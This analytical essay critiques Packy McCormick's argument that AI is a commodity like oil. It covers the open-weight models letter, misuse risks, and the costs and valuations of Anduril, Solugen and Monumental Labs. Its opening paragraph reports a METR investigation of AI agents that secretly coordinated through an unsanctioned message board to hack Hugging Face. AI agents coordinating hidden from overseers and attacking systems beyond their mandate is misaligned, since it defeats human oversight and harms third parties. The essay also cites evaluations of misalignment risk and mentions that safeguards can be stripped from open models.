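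One reader who commented on the oil essay in Not Boring worried less about a single superintelligence than about "swarms of small-ish AIs collaborating in unanticipated ways." Two years later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCormick could reply that such agents are still working on tasks people gave them, and engineers can correct them as they would any faulty machine. Perhaps they can, but then Chad's lack of ambition no longer guarantees safety, which depends on how well the engineers do their work.

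Current models do seem to pose little risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. The review was light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Even so, the reason they give is a problem for McCormick, who expects AI to remain safe while it becomes far more capable. If limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as the models improve.

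METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

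### Whether AI can replace workers and remain a commodity

In economics, a commodity is a product that is much the same whoever sells it, so no seller can charge much more than the others. AI could become a commodity in this sense and still do most paid work. But McCormick also makes a different claim, that AI multiplies human effort, much as an electric drill makes a carpenter more productive but is useless without one. His oil comparison fits AI of this kind. His $45 trillion estimate is a sum of wages, so it requires AI that can do the work without the worker.

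His own illustration has the same difficulty. He writes that gasoline did not replace the horse and buggy but let buggies carry people further and faster. That is true of the buggy, but engines replaced the horse. Another Not Boring reader objected that oil is useful only because people know how to drill for it and burn it, whereas AI supplies the knowledge itself.

McCormick's best reply is that people will still choose what to do. He writes that "We are the one who prompts" and that only the neighbors' imagination limits what Chad's town can achieve. He also borrows an argument from François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, that coping with change and novelty takes a kind of intelligence that larger models will not acquire. On that view, there will always be new problems for people to work on. But at the end of the same essay, McCormick welcomes models that can "reason on problems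 they've never seen." If such models arrive, people's remaining advantage is that they want things, and people are not usually paid to want things. A factory owner with a capable AI workforce may need only a few people to direct it.

The income would go to the owner and, as McCormick noted in Not Boring in 2023, to the companies that sell the AI and robots. Perfectly obedient AI could therefore leave many people with little money or bargaining power. Competition between suppliers would lower prices but would not replace the lost wages. Running AI models also takes many chips, so some of the laboratories' power might move to the companies that make or own the chips.

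### The open-weight letter

McCormick returned to the subject in July 2026, when the US government was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. On July 24 a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella promoted the letter, which had more than 270 signatories by August 3.

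On July 25, the day after the letter came out, McCormick backed it in Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* and said his belief had not changed since 2024. He calls signing "a selfish act" that also happens to serve consumers. He explains that businesses gain when the products used with their own become cheaper, and that almost every signatory sells something used with AI models, such as the Nvidia chips they run on or the Microsoft products they power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* adds that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, meaning a leading model whose parameters the developer keeps private. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend of July 25–26, while Anthropic did not.

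McCormick then takes the signatures as evidence about safety. He reasons that Huang and Nadella, who work at the leading edge of the technology, surely would not support spreading it if they had seen signs that models would become conscious and take over the world. He made a similar argument in 2024, when he asked whether OpenAI would put its models on every iPhone if it thought it was about to create a god.

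This argument has some merit, since executives would suffer in a catastrophe too. But McCormick has already explained the signatures without referring to safety. Signing has little downside for a company, and one more name barely changes the risk, so even a worried executive might sign. Huang and Nadella may sincerely doubt that AI will become so powerful. If so, they share McCormick's assumption, and their signatures add little independent evidence for it.

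Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) discusses the open-weight letter alongside *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 28 letter signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI laboratories. According to a reporter whom Mowshowitz quotes, Altman called the employees' letter "very important" and spoke of a need to pace AI as models become more capable. His company, OpenAI, had signed the open-weight letter. Its support for open weights therefore doesn't show that its leaders see no danger.

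### Misuse, pollution and concentrated power

In an email that McCormick prints in Not Boring, his friend Matt Kaufman, of the investment firm Collaborative Fund, warns that people can retrain open models to remove their safeguards against biological and cyber attacks. This danger doesn't depend on machines being conscious. Kaufman thinks it may not matter much yet but will once open models are more powerful and people who want to do harm notice what the models can do. He believes AI favors attackers in many areas, so he has sympathy for regulating it as tightly as weapons. McCormick published his reply for paying subscribers only.

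In his 2024 essay, McCormick granted that a more powerful tool lets a bad person do more harm, but put his trust in "a good guy with an AI." The signatories of the Microsoft letter similarly concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer cannot control a model after release, but argue that defenders need AI as good as the attackers'. This argument works fairly well for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly.

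It works less well for biology. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while building a defense would take years. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic sells closed models. But the difference in timing doesn't depend on his motives, and giving defenders an equally good model cannot remove it.

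The comparison with oil doesn't rule out restrictions either. A Not Boring reader pointed out that oil also caused global warming, so AI as oil might be "more terrifying than AI being god." Another reader replied that renewable energy could power AI and that technology had overcome earlier threats. McCormick accepts that oil brought wars and job losses that people had to deal with. But drivers never paid at the pump for the damage their fuel did to everyone else, and such damage is a standard reason to regulate even an ordinary commodity. Many governments restrict sales of ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, because people can make bombs from it. Warming also built up slowly enough for engineers to develop solar power in the meantime, whereas an engineered epidemic would allow much less time to respond.

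The best argument for open models is that restricting the most capable AI to a few laboratories is dangerous, because everyone else would have to trust those laboratories, their security and the governments that supervise them. The signatories warn that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that outsiders may not be able to tell when they fail. This argument persuades even people who reject the comparison with oil, because it gets stronger as AI gets more powerful, although the danger of misuse grows too.

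Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. He points to industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Testing before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall them afterward. McCormick's choice between promoting AI like oil and locking it down like a god leaves out this middle course, which would place little burden on most Techno-Industrials. But someone would have to decide which models pass, and if the leading laboratories had too much influence over that decision, the tests could protect them from competition, as McCormick feared in 2023.

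## Reception, and how the example companies have fared

Two readers commented under McCormick's essay in Not Boring. One doubted that high margins would survive competition, an objection that ALCOA's history helps to test. The other preferred his earlier writing on "Scenius", the creativity of a group, and liked the idea of groups that form around a project and then disband. Neither asked whether Anduril, Solugen and Monumental Labs could make things for less. Nearly three years later there is some evidence on that question, mostly about Anduril, but much of the news about these companies concerns what investors will pay for their shares.

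### Anduril's margins and valuation

Anduril makes drones, missiles and surveillance towers, mainly for the American military. In McCormick's most optimistic case, the company could earn margins of 40 to 50 percent in a market where older contractors earn 8 to 12 percent. Those contractors often work on cost-plus terms, under which the government pays their costs and adds a fee, so they have little reason to cut costs. Anduril pays for development itself and sells the finished product at a fixed price, so it keeps whatever it saves. Palmer Luckey, one of its founders, says the company promised on the first page of its pitch to investors to save taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars a year while making tens of billions itself.

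Anduril is private and does not publish its gross margin. In *Anduril's Lattice Anchored Ecosystem*, the research firm Sacra estimates it at 40 to 45 percent, which would put it at the low end of McCormick's range.

Even if that estimate is right, it makes Anduril look better against its rivals than it should. McCormick compares it with Lockheed Martin's 12 percent, but Lockheed subtracts most of its research and overhead before calculating gross margin, while Anduril subtracts its large research spending afterward. According to forecasts obtained by The Information, Anduril expected revenue of about $4.3 billion and an operating loss of $1.2 billion in 2026. At a gross margin of 40 to 45 percent, it would have $1.7 to $1.9 billion left after making its products, so the expected loss implies about $3 billion of spending on research, sales and administration.

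The company does not expect a profit until 2030, even on a measure that ignores depreciation, the wearing out of its factories and machines. Depreciation is a real cost for a business building several large plants.

Anduril has grown much faster than it planned. Weinberg, Mascarenhas and Clark reported that in early 2022 it told investors it was aiming for $1 billion in annual revenue by 2026. Sacra's *Anduril at $1B/yr* estimates that it reached that figure in 2024. Its losses are forecast to fall from more than a third of revenue in 2025 to 28 percent in 2026.

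Investors have responded to this growth. The table compares Anduril's valuation at four dates with its revenue for the same calendar year.

| Date | Valuation | Revenue for the year | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $14 billion | $1.0 billion | 14 |
| June 2025 | $30.5 billion | $2.2 billion | 14 |
| May 2026 | $61 billion | $4.3 billion (forecast) | 14 |
| October 2026 | $90 billion | $4.3 billion (forecast) | 21 |

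Anduril's valuation rose in step with its revenue until May 2026, then rose by almost half over the next five months, from $61 billion to $90 billion. The latest figure comes from an offer that lets current and former employees sell up to about $1.3 billion of their shares (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). Such a sale raises no money for Anduril's factories.

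Lockheed was worth $113 billion, or 1.7 times its revenue, when McCormick wrote, and $130 billion in July, according to Jeans and Wang (2026) in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*. The valuation under discussion would make Anduril worth more than two-thirds as much as Lockheed, which has many times its sales. Investors are already paying for the growth and margins that McCormick predicted, so Anduril's share price is not evidence that it has achieved those margins.

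### What Anduril's products cost

The best public evidence on cost is for the Barracuda-500 cruise missile. In September 2025 the head of Taiwan's military research institute said the institute aimed to build the missile locally for less than NT$6.5 million, about $216,000 (Taipei Times, 2025). Grey Dynamics' *Barracuda-500* compares that target with $1.5 to $2 million for the Tomahawk and the JASSM, two established American missiles. On those numbers the Barracuda would be 86 to 89 percent cheaper.

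The Barracuda is also a much smaller weapon. Army Recognition describes a version that carries 100 pounds of munitions more than 500 nautical miles, and warns against treating it as a direct substitute for the larger missiles. A Tomahawk or a JASSM carries a warhead of about 1,000 pounds. Per pound of payload, the Barracuda would cost about $2,160 and the larger missiles $1,500 to $2,000. This comparison undervalues the Barracuda, because ten small missiles can hit ten separate targets and a defender has to stop every one. But much of the saving comes from making a smaller weapon rather than making the same weapon more cheaply.

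Anduril has also designed the missile to be quick to make. Forecast International's *Barracuda-500M Affordable Cruise Missiles at Scale* (2026) gives a production cycle of as little as 30 hours for the ground-launched version. In May 2026 the company agreed to supply the US Army with at least 3,000 of these, at a rate of at least 1,000 a year. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the first batch is due by mid-2027 and that the contract's value is unknown. Outsiders therefore can't yet calculate the Army's price per missile or Anduril's cost to make one.

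The company's main factory, Arsenal-1 in Ohio, is at an early stage. Stassis (2026), in *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*, reports that it turned out its first aircraft, an unmanned YFQ-44A, on July 27, 2026, four months after production started. That is fast, but one aircraft is little evidence of what the hundredth will cost. Public money has also helped. Shillcock (2026), in *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line*, notes a $310 million grant from JobsOhio, the state's economic development corporation, which is nearly a third of the factory's reported $1 billion cost. A grant lowers Anduril's expenses without improving its process, and a competitor could win one too, so by McCormick's definition it is not a structural advantage.

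Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor pays the difference if a product costs more than expected, a risk that McCormick's comparison of margins leaves out. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on its KC-46 tanker aircraft, which began with a contract worth $4.4 to $4.9 billion (Fortune, 2026). Anduril limits this risk by developing products before it sells them, but it still has to get from a first aircraft to steady production at the price it promised.

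AI matters more to Anduril's products than to how it makes them. Its Lattice software combines data from cameras, radars and other sensors to detect and track objects. Sacra's *Anduril* describes how a surveillance tower that spots a suspicious vehicle can send a drone to investigate, so that a few people can supervise many machines. The customer therefore needs fewer staff. Lattice may also save Anduril some development work, since it runs on many of the company's products.

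Robots have so far contributed much less inside the factory. Chief executive Brian Schimpf told Semafor that robotic assembly lines do not make sense for Anduril yet, because "the actual dollar contribution of labor to our products is often relatively small." He expects robots to become far more useful. For now, Anduril, McCormick's best-known example, benefits little from cheap dexterity, one of the three inputs in his account. Its products are cheaper largely because it designs them around ordinary commercial parts and needs fewer specialized tools to assemble them.

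### Solugen

Solugen's figures were the most striking in the essay. Co-founder Gaurav Chakrabarti had told Bloomberg that the company's first full-scale plant, the Bioforge in Houston, was bringing in more than $100 million a year at "software-like margins" of around 60 percent. Both figures come from Solugen, a private company whose current revenue and margins are not public.

A high margin would not by itself prove that Solugen makes chemicals for less than its rivals do. A company that makes a chemical for 40 and sells it for 100 has a 60 percent margin whether its rivals spend 80 or 30 to make the same chemical. If they spend 30, its margin depends on customers who will pay extra, perhaps because they want a product made without petroleum. McCormick says that Solugen competes first on price and customer experience, and that the climate benefits come later in the sales pitch. To show a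 cost advantage, Solugen would have to publish its cost per ton for a chemical and compare it with the cost of the petroleum-based version, but McCormick gives no such figure.

The company's early history fits his advice to begin with expensive products. One of its first was Ode to Clean, a hydrogen peroxide cleaning wipe that sold for $4 to $5 a pack. Contrary Research reports that Solugen expected the partnership behind the wipes to bring it more than $4 million in the first year. Solugen put the proceeds toward larger-scale production, converted an exploded chemical plant into a pilot plant in 2018, and broke ground on the Bioforge in 2020. However, people who buy wipes pay for a brand and some convenience, while factories that buy chemicals by the truckload compare prices closely.

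Solugen also believed that by 2030 it could build a library of enzymes and catalysts capable of producing 90 percent of chemicals. Even if it could make those chemicals in its laboratory, it might not be able to sell all of them at a profit. Revenue of $100 million is 0.0025 percent of the $4 trillion chemicals market that McCormick cites.

Solugen's later milestones mostly concern financing and construction. The company reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2021, according to InnovationMap, and $2 billion in 2022, according to *Solugen*, a TexAu company profile last updated in April 2026. In 2024 it secured a $213.6 million loan from the US Department of Energy, with conditions it had to meet for the financing to proceed. *Solugen* adds that the company raised another $50 million in March for organic nitrogen fertilizer and that its second Bioforge, in Minnesota, was still under construction.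 The second plant will show whether Solugen can repeat what it did in Houston, and at what cost.

AI could help Solugen find better enzymes, but McCormick's case for the company doesn't depend on AI. It is based on the enzymes reducing heat, waste and processing steps.

### Monumental Labs

Of the example companies, Monumental Labs uses AI most directly in production, and it also has the least evidence behind it. Its founder, Micah Springut, told McCormick that stone is "a cheap material being sold like a Cadillac", and he hopes AI-guided robots can make stone cheaper than concrete. McCormick writes that the company's first carvings earn high margins, but he gives no revenue, valuation or price per block.

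Even if robots did all the work and cost nothing, the company's stone would become only three to five times cheaper, because McCormick puts labor at 70 to 80 percent of the cost. Suppose a finished piece costs 100, of which 75 is labor. With free robots it would still cost 25, and with robots that cost a third as much as the masons they replaced, it would cost 50. If a stone wall now costs ten times as much as a concrete one, the company will need other savings too in order to match concrete's price.

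Springut thinks a stone building could do without much of the drywall and other material that builders add to hide reinforced structures people don't want to see. He also thinks Monumental Labs could buy quarries, or sell complete buildings and keep the margin that other firms now earn.

McCormick expects the company to need warehouses full of robots, a great deal of capital and trucks to haul heavy stone across the country. It would also need changes to building codes, which he expects the concrete lobby and construction unions to resist. Sculpture avoids most of these problems because statues don't have to support a building. Success in sculpture would show that people will pay for stone carved by robots, but not that stone can compete with concrete as a structural material.

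### How McCormick changed the idea

When McCormick returned to the subject in May 2024, he repeated his original definition but applied it to a wider range of companies. His follow-up in Not Boring lists Earth AI, which uses AI and drilling rigs to look for minerals, and Astro Mechanica, which wants to make supersonic flight economical. It also lists Worldcoin, which uses biometrics to verify that someone is human. Worldcoin does not make an existing physical good more cheaply, so it is hard to see how it meets the definition.

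His historical examples changed as well. He writes that today's industrial incumbents were once Techno-Industrials themselves, and points to Boeing, whose 707 used jet engines to halve travel times in 1958. Boeing's advantage was speed, whereas ALCOA and Carnegie Steel, the models in his first essay, had won on cost. The broader version covers more of the companies that investors admire, but it is harder to prove wrong, because almost any newcomer that succeeds in a physical industry will have done something better than the incumbents.

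The follow-up is clearer about where AI belongs. McCormick separates information industries, such as finance and knowledge work, from matter industries, such as energy and agriculture. In knowledge work, he argues, AI can be enough on its own, and hardware would only add cost and complexity. In matter industries, software has "only nibbled around the edges", and a company has to combine it with better machines, materials or energy.

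McCormick calls Anduril "the prime example" of a Techno-Industrial, and by Trae Stephens's rule of one big winner per industry, it should dominate defense. Other defense startups have since attracted a lot of money. Sacra reports that Shield AI has raised more than $2 billion and that Saronic, which builds autonomous boats, raised $1.75 billion in a single round. Sacra expects several companies to succeed, partly because the Pentagon buys through many separate offices and prefers to spread its contracts around. Fundraising doesn't show whether Stephens's rule holds, but an investor who followed his advice to look outside defense would have passed over both companies.

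In McCormick's "Vertical Integrators" essays, a lower price is only one of the ways a company can beat an incumbent. "The Electric Slide", which he wrote with the engineer Sam D'Amico in August 2025, covers the batteries, motors and power electronics that many such companies need, and China's lead in making them. That lead is awkward for an American company that plans to assemble the best available parts, because its suppliers may be in China, where he expects the cheapest copies to be made.

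### "Techno-industrial" elsewhere

Other writers used similar language at about the same time. In February 2024 the technology publication Pirate Wires ran a "Techno-Industrialist Manifesto", which argued that high growth would come from production, not AI. McCormick agrees that production is important, but he counts AI among the things that will make it cheaper. The disagreement matters most for a company like Monumental Labs, whose whole plan depends on machines that can do skilled work. A missile maker that saves money through simpler designs could fit either view.

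In 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Progress, American Compass and the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation published the "Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook", a collection of proposals for what the federal government should do to rebuild American industry. Not Boring featured it. The shared term does not show that the playbook borrowed from McCormick, since people were writing about "techno-industrial" society decades earlier.

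The playbook uses the word for a government program, while McCormick uses it for a kind of company. In practice the two overlap. Anduril sells mainly to governments and built its factory with help from a state grant, and Solugen sought a loan from the Department of Energy.
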